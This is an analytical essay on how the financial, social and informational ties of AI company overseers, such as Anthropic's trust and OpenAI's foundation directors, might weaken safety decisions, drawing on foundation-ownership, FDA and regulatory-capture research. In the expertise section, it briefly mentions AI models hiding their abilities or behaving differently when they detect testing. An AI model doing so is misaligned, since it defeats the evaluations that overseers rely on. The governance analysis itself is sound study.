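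An interested party has funded some of the research. In 2020 the Carlsberg Foundation, itself an enterprise foundation, gave Thomsen about DKK 1.05 million for *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*, a project on how such foundations contribute to business and society. The grant came after the survival study and doesn't make the later results wrong, but the less favourable German findings deserve some weight.

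### Novo Nordisk's new board

In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed that a nonprofit owner unhappy with a company can force an overhaul of its board. The foundation had more than 70% of the votes in Novo Nordisk with only about a quarter of the shares, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Forces Board Overhaul, Proposes Ex-CEO as Interim Chair*.

On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its board and the Foundation had failed to agree on the board's future membership. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity. The Foundation wanted a much bigger change, and it had enough votes to get it. The chair, Helge Lund, left with the vice chair and five independent directors. On 14 November, Novo Nordisk reported, shareholders elected as the new chair Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had run the company from 2000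 to 2016.

The reported reasons for Novo Nordisk's board dispute were commercial. Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman to Step Down in Board Rift Over Pace of Change* (2025) describes a disagreement about how fast the company should change after its share price slumped and it fell behind its American rival Eli Lilly. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation* reports that the Foundation wanted faster structural change and wanted the company to regain momentum. Particle.news adds that the Foundation wanted a strategy focused on American consumers because sales growth of Wegovy had slowed. None of these accounts mentions a danger to patients.

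The Foundation also had a charitable reason to care about sales, since weak sales eventually leave it less money for grants. The OpenAI Foundation's directors have the same reason.

The episode supports part of the argument for giving overseers a stake. The Novo Nordisk Foundation noticed that the company was struggling and, within a month, replaced most of the directors elected by shareholders. Anthropic's trustees, who gain nothing from the company's success, left a board seat empty for more than four months in 2026. But the foundation was responding to a falling share price, which anyone could see. An overseer of an AI company would have to notice a danger while the share price was still rising, and then slow the company down.

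Critics of OpenAI have cited the Novo Nordisk Foundation as an example of better separation between a charity and its company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports their argument that the Foundation has a fully independent board, whereas OpenAI's two boards have mostly the same members. Sørensen's appointment as chair of Novo Nordisk weakens the contrast a little. The Deccan Herald lists him as "not independent" because of his other roles. Novo Holdings, which manages the Foundation's investments, said he would chair Novo Nordisk only for a limited period, and replaced him as its own chair.

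### Hershey's failed sale

The Milton Hershey School Trust in Pennsylvania is a charity that depends on one company. It funds a boarding school for about 1,700 children from poor families. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that the trust owned roughly 30% of the Hershey chocolate company and controlled over 75% of the votes through a special class of shares. Hershey stock made up more than half of the trust's $8.8 billion in assets.

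This dependence had once made the company's managers very cautious. After the Second World War, the chief executive worried that a jump in cocoa prices could hurt the school. He rationed Hershey's products and built silos for an enormous reserve of cocoa beans while his competitors expanded. Klick and Sitkoff think this missed opportunity is partly why Hershey never became as international as Mars or Nestlé.

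In December 2001, the attorney general's office urged the trustees to spread the school's money across more investments. In 2002, the trustees planned to do so by selling control of Hershey, and when the news broke on 25 July, the company's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day. But the attorney general, Mike Fisher, was by then running for governor, and people in the town of Hershey feared that a buyer would close factories.

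Fisher went to court on 12 August and won a temporary order against the sale on 4 September. At the hearing, a former Hershey chief executive predicted job losses and said there were "very many more things in life more important than money". The trustees' investment adviser testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as a typical university's, but admitted it had always produced enough income for the school. The trustees appealed, then dropped the sale later that month, and the shares fell to $65.

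Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion in total, after allowing for movements in the wider market. The Trust lost about $850 million of this, or $500,000 for every child at the school. They argue that the jump in July also reflects badly on the trustees. If the trustees had been using their votes to make the company run well, investors should not have expected so much improvement from a new owner.

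This fits poorly with the claim that people look after what they own. The Trust had billions of dollars at stake, but the trustees would not personally have received the extra profits from a better-run company. Directors of the OpenAI Foundation are in the same position. An institutional stake can give them a reason to worry about losing money but little reason to do the hard work of supervision.

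The $2.7 billion is less convincing as a measure of the harm to society. Some of the jump in the share price may have come from hopes that a buyer would overpay, in which case Hershey's shareholders would have gained at the expense of the buyer's. The share price also left out what workers would lose if factories closed. And Hershey is only one case, as Klick and Sitkoff recognise.

The Hershey case shows that an attorney general can act quickly against a charity. Fisher stopped the sale in just over three weeks, about the length of notice the OpenAI Foundation must give California before agreeing to a change of control. But he acted for the town, although the Trust's main purpose was to help the children. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* strongly criticises his argument that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust.

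That argument could help an attorney general who wanted to protect the public from a dangerous AI model. But politicians can see local jobs more easily than the risk of an accident. If the OpenAI Foundation halted a major release and employees faced layoffs, California's attorney general might feel pressure to side with the employees.

### Patience and safety halts

A patient owner should find it easier to accept a delay, because this year's revenue matters less to someone who expects to own the company for decades. If the owner in the earlier example disregarded the lost sales and put the cost of a delay at 0.5% of OpenAI's value instead of 5%, a much lower risk of an accident would be enough to make them wait. That threshold would be closer to the one at which waiting was better for the public.

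But patience makes little difference if the delay lets a rival take the lead permanently. An owner determined to keep its company alive might also be especially reluctant to stop the product the company depends on.

Thomsen and colleagues did not measure accidents, recalls or injuries, so we can't tell from their results whether foundation-owned companies are safer for outsiders. The caution they found mostly concerns debt. Hershey's stockpile of cocoa was cautious in a similar way, because it protected the school's income and did nothing for anyone outside the company. A more relevant case than Hershey's stockpile or the board changes at Novo Nordisk would be a foundation that made its company withdraw a profitable medicine before a regulator required it.

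OpenAI also differs financially from most of these companies. Eldar and Ørberg explain that the income model suits businesses with steady profits, such as strong consumer brands and drug companies with patents. Thomsen and colleagues add that a foundation-owned company needs enough cash of its own to pay for much of its growth. OpenAI loses large sums and repeatedly raises money from investors. It would still need those investors during a long delay, even if its Foundation wants to be patient.

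### The American limit on business holdings

American law discourages the Danish arrangement. A private foundation, which typically gets most of its money from one donor or a small group, generally may not own more than 20% of a business. If it doesn't sell the excess in time, it faces a tax of up to 200% of the excess. Congress introduced the limit in 1969 because it worried that rich families were using tax-exempt foundations to keep control of their companies while little money reached charity.

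Neither the limit nor the 5% payout rule for private foundations applies to the OpenAI Foundation, because it is legally a public charity. Some commentators thought the 2025 restructuring had turned it into a private foundation, but Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which Altman signed in November 2025, also reports that the Foundation is not a private foundation.

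If it lost this status, its stake of about 22% would exceed the limit by roughly two percentage points. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation, it would have to sell about $25 billion of shares or risk a tax of up to $50 billion. It could keep the other 20%, worth $250 billion, so the limit would barely reduce its financial interest in a release.

The rule was a response to founders who wanted to keep control, which is a different problem from the one at OpenAI. Eldar and Ørberg argue that the law should guard less against founders and donors and more against investors. They want stronger safeguards where a nonprofit controls a business for a social purpose, because investors may push the business away from that purpose.

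At the clothing company Patagonia, a nonprofit has the right to the profits and spends them on environmental causes. A purpose trust, the same kind of body as Anthropic's Trust, controls the company and makes sure that it produces its clothes sustainably. Eldar and Ørberg explain that Patagonia divided the two roles for tax reasons, but the result is close to the earlier proposal to divide the OpenAI Foundation in two. The trust can insist on a more expensive fabric without having less to give away, because the nonprofit makes the grants.

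## Indirect financial ties of overseers who hold no shares

Neil Buddy Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, and is not allowed to own shares in the company. According to Financial Express, he will soon also be one of the first managers of a charitable fund that holds 5% of Anthropic's stock. He can't spend that money on himself, but he will have more of it to give away if the share price rises.

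An overseer without shares can have many ties like this, and the directors whom Anthropic's trustees choose hold shares themselves.

### How to judge a tie

| Tie | Example | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A trustee's think tank receives a grant from the company | The grant is due for renewal |
| Funder | A donor to her charity owns shares in the company | Most of the donor's wealth is in those shares |
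| Other investments | A director owns part of a supplier or customer | One contract would change the value of that business |
| Family | Her husband holds stock options | The options are a large part of their savings |
| Expected donations | A founder may give shares to causes she works for | The founder can still change his mind |
| Later job | She hopes to work for the company | The managers she oversees would decide whether to hire her |

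A financial tie matters more if it is large compared with what the overseer or her organisation already has, if the money reaches her directly, and if a single safety decision could change it. Suppose a trustee runs a charity with a budget of $100 million a year. If the company has already committed to giving the charity $5 million a year for five years, that grant gives her little reason to approve a release. A $1 million grant that comes up for renewal next month might give her more.

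Section 208 of the US federal criminal code similarly bars a government official from taking part in a matter that would affect the finances of her spouse, her minor children, an organisation she works for or helps to run, or an employer with whom she is negotiating a job. The law does not cover a donation that she only hopes for.

### How drug advisers vote

The outside experts who advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines are a useful comparison because they judge the safety of other people's products and must report their financial interests. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed more than 15,000 votes that 1,379 of these advisers cast between 1997 and 2011. The last column of the table gives the results as probabilities, assuming that an adviser with no ties is equally likely to vote either way.

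| Adviser's ties | Odds of voting for the drug's maker, compared with no ties | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically clear) | 54% |
| To the maker only | 1.49 | 60% |
| A seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | 4.97 | 83% |

Advisory boards may have produced the largest difference because a doctor who sits on one gets to know the company's staff and helps with its plans. But companies also invite doctors who already like their drugs, so some of these advisers would probably have voted the same way without the money.

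Ties to several competitors seem to do less harm than ties to one. If this is also true of AI, a think tank funded by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have less reason to favour one of them than a think tank funded by Anthropic alone. The jointly funded think tank might still go easy on all three on a question they agree on, such as whether the law should require longer testing.

In an earlier study of 221 FDA meetings, Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that at least one adviser disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of advisers stood aside. Removing the conflicted advisers would not have reversed the result of any vote they examined. This finding offers less reassurance about AI companies, because an FDA committee often has a dozen or more members to outvote a biased one, while Anthropic's safety and risk committee has only two members.

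Overseers can also be paid after they vote. For *Hidden conflicts?* (2018), the journalist Charles Piller looked up later payments to 107 doctors who had voted on new drugs. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 from the makers of drugs they had voted to approve or from competitors, and 26 received more than $100,000. Some of the money was research funding, and the payments don't prove that any doctor voted in the hope of being paid. But disclosure forms completed before the meetings could not have included these payments.

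### Shares for the Trust's directors

Anthropic pays each trustee a fixed $400,000 a year in cash, and Shah gets another $25,000 as chair. Starting with the 2027 annual meeting, an outside director will receive $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in stock each year. An ordinary director's total will equal Shah's, but about three-quarters of it will rise and fall with the share price.

In 2023 Anthropic said that directors side with shareholders partly because they are paid in stock, but it will now pay the Trust's appointees in stock.

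The prospectus also lists these directors' existing holdings. The table values each share at $74, the midpoint of the price range reported in Financial Express. It includes Chris Liddell on the assumption that the Trust chose him.

| Director | Shares before the offering | Approximate value | Possible further purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | $0.7 million | Up to $300 million, by a charitable fund |
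| Chris Liddell | 9,410 | $0.7 million | Up to $3 million, with his wife |
| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | $13 million | None reported |

Narasimhan bought most of his stake through a company that he and his wife own, which paid just under $10 million for 16,977 preferred shares. Those appear to have become 169,770 ordinary shares, which at $74 each would be worth about $2.6 million more than the company paid.

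Narasimhan and Liddell are the two members of the safety and risk committee. If a delay cut Anthropic's value by 5%, Narasimhan would lose about $650,000 and Liddell about $35,000. Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, can afford that loss, but even a small stake might affect how he interprets an unclear test. This would be easy to avoid by choosing committee members with no stake in the company.

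For Hastings, the charitable purchase would matter far more than his own shares. The buyer would be a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants but can't take his money back. If the fund bought the full $300 million, a 5% fall in value would cost it $15 million. The Los Angeles Times reported that Hastings gave Bowdoin College $50 million for work on AI and humanity, so the loss would equal nearly a third of that gift. He clearly cares what his donations can achieve, so the loss could influence him even though it wouldn't make him poorer.

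The same table in the prospectus can also understate a director's financial interest. Financial Express reports that Yasmin Razavi, whom the Trust did not appoint, has no shares in her own name. But she is a general partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic stock, and partners in venture capital firms usually receive a portion of their funds' profits. She formally disclaims ownership of the funds' shares. Daniela Amodei's entry, by contrast, includes her husband's options and stock units.

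### A charitable fund with 5% of Anthropic

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. It might give money to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people, or help workers harmed by AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. thezvi adds that the shares won't carry votes, so helping to manage them won't give Shah any extra control over Anthropic.

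At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the fund's 5% would be worth $75 billion. The fund could also receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, if the board agrees. Anthropic did not disclose the baseline when it announced the fund.

Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion, so the board can make the first extra grant at $2.25 trillion. At a company value of $2.24 trillion, the fund's stake is worth $112 billion. A rise of less than half a percent would let the board increase that stake to 7%, worth nearly $158 billion. A safety delay that kept Anthropic just below the threshold could therefore cost the fund over $45 billion, at least until the price recovered.

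This is a much stronger incentive than ordinary shares would give. It resembles the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, except that the fund could benefit long before 2040. The board's discretion helps a little, because directors could refuse the extra shares if managers had reached the threshold recklessly. But Shah, who also helps choose directors, would then have a reason to want ones who would approve the shares.

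The fund's tie to Anthropic is direct and so large that one release could change the fund's value by billions of dollars. Shah's own wealth still won't depend on the share price, but as a manager of the fund he will be in much the same position as a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

One argument for having Shah help manage the fund is that he has spent his career in global health and would probably spend the money better than an executive with no experience of charity. Anthropic has promised more detail on how it will run the fund. It could still bar trustees from managing it, or let them do so only if they stand aside from the Trust's decisions about directors.

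### The founders' promised billions

Anthropic's founders have promised 80% of their stock to charity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued that stock at nearly $80 billion, based on the last private share price. Four weeks later, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the same 80% at $112 billion because the share price had risen.

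The founders' holdings, as listed in Financial Express, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds roughly $1.4 billion to the value of their pledges. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of Anthropic's staff also take part in a scheme in which the company matches the equity they pledge to charity. Canelakes gives the match as up to three to one. Together with the Public Benefit Fund, the founders' and staff's pledges cover about a fifth of Anthropic's shares.

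Some of this money could easily go to causes that trustees work on. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which helps poor countries get medicines. If the founders gave 1% of their $112 billion to charities like his, the gift would be worth over $1.1 billion. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost the charities $56 million.

This tie is uncertain for any one trustee, because a founder would first have to choose her charity. But according to both articles, the filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, and the people who can revoke it run the company she oversees. She might worry about offending a possible donor even if no founder had ever mentioned a donation to her. A founder who had already transferred the shares to an independent foundation would have much less such influence.

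The trustees and the founders also come from overlapping charitable circles. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic's leaders were close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to make donations do the most good, and that at least two of the original trustees had ties to it. One was Zach Robinson, who later became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Such an organisation could gain a lot from rich new donors who share its outlook.

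Money from an early investor has also reached organisations linked to current trustees. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. The foundation he set up with his wife, Cari Tuna, has been one of the largest funders of GiveWell, a charity evaluator where Shah was formerly managing director. GiveWell has in turn funded programmes at the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The couple's money has also supported the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that Anthropic named as Richard Fontaine's employer when he became a trustee.

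These links are weak by comparison. Moskovitz made most of his fortune at Facebook and was giving large sums to charity long before Anthropic existed, so delaying a Claude model would barely affect his donations. Shah had left GiveWell before he joined the Trust.

The Trust's own budget is a closer tie to Anthropic, which paid the Trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Fees for five trustees over that period would come to about $1.5 million, so most of the money presumably went to other things, such as lawyers or staff. The money makes the trustees more independent in practice if they use it to hire people who can question Anthropic's safety tests, but it would make them less independent if Anthropic could cut the budget after a disagreement.

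### Business interests at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors have had a different kind of indirect tie, through companies that buy from OpenAI, sell to it or compete with it. Adam D'Angelo's company Quora runs Poe, an app that offers chatbots from OpenAI and several rivals. Quora is therefore OpenAI's customer, but Poe competes with ChatGPT for users. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service agents using models from OpenAI and others.

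It is hard to say which way such interests push a director. A better OpenAI model could improve Quora's Poe service or take away its customers. The board's stated reason for dismissing Sam Altman did not involve Quora.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that looks for security weaknesses in AI systems. This gives him a financial reason to want AI companies to do more testing, which fits his role on the committee. But AI companies are Gray Swan's likely customers, so angering one would be awkward for him.

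Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the investment firm Greylock, resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest as Greylock invested in companies that used OpenAI's technology.

Altman's outside investments have attracted the most attention. He held no equity in OpenAI directly, but the company said on its website that he had a small indirect interest through a fund at the start-up investor Y Combinator that had invested in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. That interest was tiny compared with his stakes in companies that might do business with OpenAI.

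In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay Reddit for access to its users' posts. Altman and entities connected to him had owned nearly 9% of Reddit before it listed that March, and the share price rose by about 10% on the news. If he still held the whole stake, he would have gained tens of millions of dollars on paper. OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that he was a shareholder, and said its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal.

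Altman also chaired Oklo, a nuclear power company that hoped to sell electricity to data centres. He stepped down in April 2025, and Oklo said this could make it easier for the company to work with AI companies, possibly including OpenAI. Taylor told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that Altman had followed OpenAI's policies and been open about his investments.

OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed Altman's dismissal. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish a table of its directors' shares and stock pay like the one in Anthropic's prospectus. It will have to publish one before it goes public, and outsiders will then be able to compare the two companies' directors fully.

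### Which remedies would work

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and nobody could have calculated the value of Narasimhan's shares without it. But it may not improve anyone's judgment. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the payment and about $24 when they did, perhaps because advisers felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the increase.

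Recusal, in which a conflicted overseer takes no part in a decision, works well for a contract like OpenAI's with Reddit, because other directors could judge the price without Altman. It can't solve the problem of directors who own shares in the company itself. If every Anthropic director with a direct or indirect interest in the share price were recused from a vote on releasing a model, none of the six directors named in its prospectus could vote.

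For these directors, the better remedy is to hold no shares. Anthropic could pay the Trust's directors entirely in cash and ask them to sell the shares they already own. Replacing four directors' stock with cash would cost $1.3 million a year. thezvi reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $1.3 million every ten minutes.

A director who sold her shares might have to pay tax on her gains, and she could sell only when she had no inside information. Some candidates might also turn down a seat without stock, although the trustees' fees suggest that Anthropic can attract distinguished people with cash. Shares may make directors work harder, which is a reason to keep some directors who hold them on the board but a weak reason to put those directors on the safety committee.

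The rules for financial auditors are stricter. American auditors may have no direct financial interest in a company they audit, not even one share, and no material indirect interest. Anthropic's trustees would meet the first requirement, but Shah's role at the Public Benefit Fund would at least raise doubts about the second. Narasimhan and Liddell would fail outright.

A cooling-off period deals with rewards that overseers might receive after they leave. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm generally can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. Anthropic could similarly bar trustees from taking a job at the company or accepting its shares for two years after they leave. The founders could promise not to donate to any organisation a trustee runs until those two years have passed.

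The donation rule could do real harm. A good health charity might lose money for medicines because its chief executive was also a trustee. The founders could reduce the problem by giving their shares to a foundation that chose its own grants without consulting them. Otherwise, making the trustee choose between the two posts would be fairer than making the charity's patients go without medicines.

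## How overseers without a stake can still be captured

An overseer is captured when she comes to serve the company's interests instead of her mandate. She may gain nothing from this and may not notice it. Rules on shares, donations and later jobs can't stop her from coming to see decisions as the company's managers do.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak points out that American regulators generally adopted the banks' favoured positions in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. When a customer sued Citibank over late fees in 1992, the bank's regulator proposed a rule during the case that helped the bank win. Many regulators later worked for the industry, and 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. But Kwak thinks officials may also have sincerely believed that free financial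 markets were good for the public. He uses the term "cultural capture" for the social pressures that made this belief easy to adopt.

### Who chooses the overseer

Managers don't need to influence an overseer if they can help choose one who already agrees with them. An overseer they chose may also feel grateful or want to stay on good terms with them.

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) counted the directors who had joined a company's board after its chief executive took office. These "co-opted" directors held an average of 47% of the seats at large, medium-sized and small American companies between 1996 and 2010. Boards are usually more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly, but this link was about two-thirds weaker when the co-opted proportion was one standard deviation higher. Chief executives with more co-opted directors were also paid more,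 although their pay didn't depend more on results.

Directors' independence under the usual definition explained little. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive held about 35% of seats, and boards with more of them were quicker to dismiss a chief executive over poor results.

A successful chief executive might keep her job for years and see most of the board replaced in that time, without the new directors protecting her. To address this possibility, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that forced some companies to appoint more independent directors. These companies' boards became more co-opted for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's performance, and the results mostly held. The measure of dismissals was rough, however, because the researchers treated any chief executive who left before age 60 as forced out.

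Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, also link co-opted boards to stronger takeover defences, higher pay for managers and poor financial performance. All these findings concern harm to shareholders, but directors who are reluctant to question a chief executive about profits will probably be reluctant to question her about safety too, although she might feel freer to delay a dangerous product if the board won't dismiss her over weak profits.

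Anthropic's chief executive is a founder, so the measure would count every outside director as co-opted, which would be misleading because the Trust chose most of them. Who chooses the trustees matters more. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and Anthropic says the existing trustees now select new ones "in consultation with the company". This could mean anything from asking for suggestions to giving managers an informal veto. Trustees who depend on managers' cooperation might drop a candidate the managers disliked, even though the trustees have the right to insist.

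At OpenAI, every current director except Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo joined after Altman was dismissed and reinstated in 2023. Someone who agreed with the dismissal might not have wanted the job or been offered it.

### Information from managers

An AI company's staff run most of the tests on its models and write the summaries that overseers read. They can mislead an overseer without lying, by leaving out an inconclusive test or describing an alarming result as something the next version will fix. They can also send too much information. Kwak describes research by Wendy Wagner on "information capture", in which companies overwhelm a regulator with complicated material that it has no time to check.

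Companies also talk to regulators far more than their critics do. In early 2011, the head of the American agency that oversees derivatives said large institutions or corporations probably accounted for over 90% of its 475 meetings in the previous five months. But hearing from critics may not be enough. In 2003, Citibank's regulator received more than 2,700 letters about two proposed rules that would override state laws. Most of those that weren't form letters opposed the rules, but the regulator still refused to change the central point.

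CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* notes that regulators need frequent contact with firms to do their work, because the firms know more than the regulators do. This makes it hard to tell whether a given relationship is essential or corrupting.

The Trust's right to be notified of major corporate actions doesn't clearly cover the results of safety tests. Anthropic says the trustees advise its leaders on "critical decisions", but unless the unpublished trust agreement gives them stronger rights, managers can largely choose which decisions are critical enough to mention. The trustees might not hear about a training run that seemed routine when it began.

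OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has better access, because its chair, Zico Kolter, receives the same papers as the company's directors. But managers prepare those papers too. To check them, he would need to question the researchers who ran the tests, preferably without their bosses in the room.

### Expertise and staff

An overseer who can't follow the evidence has to judge the people presenting it. Kwak argues that regulators rely more on such judgments when an issue is complicated and they have few resources to study it. For example, banks wanted to use their own statistical models to decide how much capital they needed. The old rules assumed that every mortgage was exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Famous economists supported the new models, though nobody had properly tested them in practice. A regulator who couldn't follow the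 mathematics had an obvious reason to side with the economists.

An AI overseer faces a similar choice when researchers disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities during tests. If she can't follow the argument, she may side with whoever seems more impressive, and that could easily be the company's chief scientist.

Of the first five trustees, only Paul Christiano worked on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Later trustees were experts in national security, law, economics and physics. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists AI safety first among the fields trustees are meant to have expertise in. But when Ben Bernanke joined, the company described the trustees' experience as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics. thezvi concludes that the Trust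 looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees' main power is to choose directors, which takes good judgment of people more than an ability to read test results. But they haven't chosen directors who can read those results either. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who heads a drug company, and a former White House official. Narasimhan must know a lot about testing dangerous products, which is useful, but AI models, unlike medicines, can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

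Kolter and Christiano of the SSC can recognise a weak argument about a model, but they serve part-time and apparently have no staff of their own. If they doubted a result, they would probably have to ask OpenAI's employees to repeat the test.

### Friendship and status

Stock exchange rules on independence cover jobs, payments and relatives, but not friends. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at the hundred largest American companies. They recorded whether the two shared a university, home region, academic subject or industry background, and whether both had served in the military. They usually counted a director as socially tied only if there were at least two such links.

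87% of boards had an independent majority by the conventional definition. The share fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim also excluded directors with social ties to the chief executive. At Cardinal Health, for example, ten of the 13 directors in 2000 were conventionally independent, but only five of those ten had no social tie to the chief executive. One of the other five came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

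Boards that were independent in both senses paid the chief executive about $3.3 million a year less (average pay was $12.8 million). They were also more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company did badly. A shared background doesn't prove that two people are friends, and companies that pay generously may differ in other ways. But if background were irrelevant, distinguishing directors by it should have made no difference to the results.

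This is a problem for AI companies. Two people who studied computer science and work in the AI industry already have two links, so many of the experts best able to judge a model would count as socially tied to the managers they oversee. Christiano, for example, may now oversee former OpenAI colleagues.

Kwak suggests that social contact affects judgment because people trust members of their own group, defer to those with high status, and dislike disappointing anyone they will meet again. In one experiment, researchers gave some players a star after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. In a supermarket, cashiers worked faster when a productive colleague stood behind them, but only if they often shared shifts with that colleague.

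A casual remark can reveal an overseer's loyalties. When staff from America's new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the bank's usual regulator. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and they may likewise come to think of the company's managers as "us".

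AI executives have plenty of status. They brief presidents, and some of them are worth billions of dollars. Ben Bernanke and Reed Hastings are famous and successful enough that the executives' status probably matters less to them than it would to a young academic.

Kwak's evidence has serious limits. Much of it comes from experiments in which students or other volunteers played for small sums, not from officials making policy. He accepts that a financial crisis doesn't prove regulators were captured, because a sensible policy can turn out badly. He also says it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, since an official can always give other reasons for it. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) repeats this concession and adds that data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children are hard to find.

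Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to measure the effect directly. They anonymously surveyed staff at the Dutch central bank and markets regulator who supervised financial firms, asking, for example, whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it slightly more. Those who identified with it more also said their boss would rate their work lower.

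This evidence is suggestive but weak. The scores explained only about 3% of the variation in supervisors' formal reviews. Supervisors can also do their job badly without being lenient towards banks, and a captured supervisor might think she was doing very well.

### The belief that the company must lead

Anthropic and OpenAI were founded by people who thought that AI could be dangerous and that careful developers should be among the first to build it. An overseer who accepts this argument may conclude that anything that slows the company down makes the world less safe.

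In the earlier worked example, an overseer without shares would delay a model if the chance of a preventable accident was above 0.2%. Suppose she also believes that a delay would let a careless rival take the lead, raising the chance of an equally bad accident by one percentage point. Since such an accident would do $5 trillion of harm, she would add $50 billion to the cost of delay and wait only if the chance of a preventable accident was above 1.2%. That was also the threshold for a Foundation director who had a 26% stake, worth $130 billion, and cared a tenth as much about the public's money as about the Foundation's. A belief about rivals can therefore influence a decision as much as a stake of that size.

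The belief may also be correct, and an overseer would be wrong to ignore rivals. But she would probably get her estimate of one percentage point from the company, whose managers' money and reputations depend on staying ahead. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

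The banking regulators who believed in free markets also had a respectable argument. One way to tell whether an overseer has been persuaded or captured is to ask what would change her mind. If she thinks the company should release a model both when it is ahead, to stay ahead, and when it is behind, to catch up, no test result is likely to persuade her to wait.

### Fear of the damage a halt would do

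An overseer can believe a model is dangerous and still do nothing because she is afraid of ruining the company. This kind of fear helped bring Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

Anthropic's contracts also give its overseers reason to worry. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, whether or not it uses the computers. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for at least two years of these payments even if it earned nothing.

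This suggests that a six-month delay to one model would hurt the company but come nowhere near destroying it. thezvi's total for all the company's computing commitments is much higher, at roughly $800 billion, so a halt lasting several years would be much more dangerous. Trustees who looked at the accounts themselves would find it easier to resist a manager who said any delay would destroy the company.

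### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales, who studied how shareholders vote when profits conflict with their values, call a company's gradual loss of its social aims "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers to buy a listed company, abandon its good behaviour and share the extra profit with shareholders. Each small shareholder knows that her decision won't determine the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it and accepts the higher price. Directors who expect such a bid may abandon the good behaviour themselves to prevent a takeover.

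*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter on "superstakeholders", argues that private AI companies, which face no threat of takeover, drift instead because they depend on staff and suppliers whom they pay partly in shares. A start-up can't afford to pay them entirely in cash.

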